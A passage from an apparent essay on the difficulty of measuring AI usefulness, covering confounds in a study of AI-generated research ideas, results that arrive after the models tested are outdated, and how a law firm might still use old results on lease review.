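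A skilled person can also get a good result from a poor output. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to supply the method, so the project's success would no longer have been evidence about the original idea. Random assignment kept the best researchers from choosing the best ideas, but the two small groups still differed. The people who carried out AI ideas rated themselves more familiar with the topic (3.4 out of 5, against 2.9 for the others), which should have helped those ideas, but they also spent less time on the work (94 hours, against 113), which may have hurt them.

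Results also arrive late. The second Penda trial appeared in June 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model. A developer in METR's first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found a slowdown believable a few months earlier but much harder to believe with the newer models, and thought anyone who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake.

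A firm that waits to see how its leases turn out will probably be using another model by then. But the same partner may still be reviewing leases with the same checklist, and the firm can use the old results to judge how far to trust both, as long as the new model's errors are about as easy to spot.
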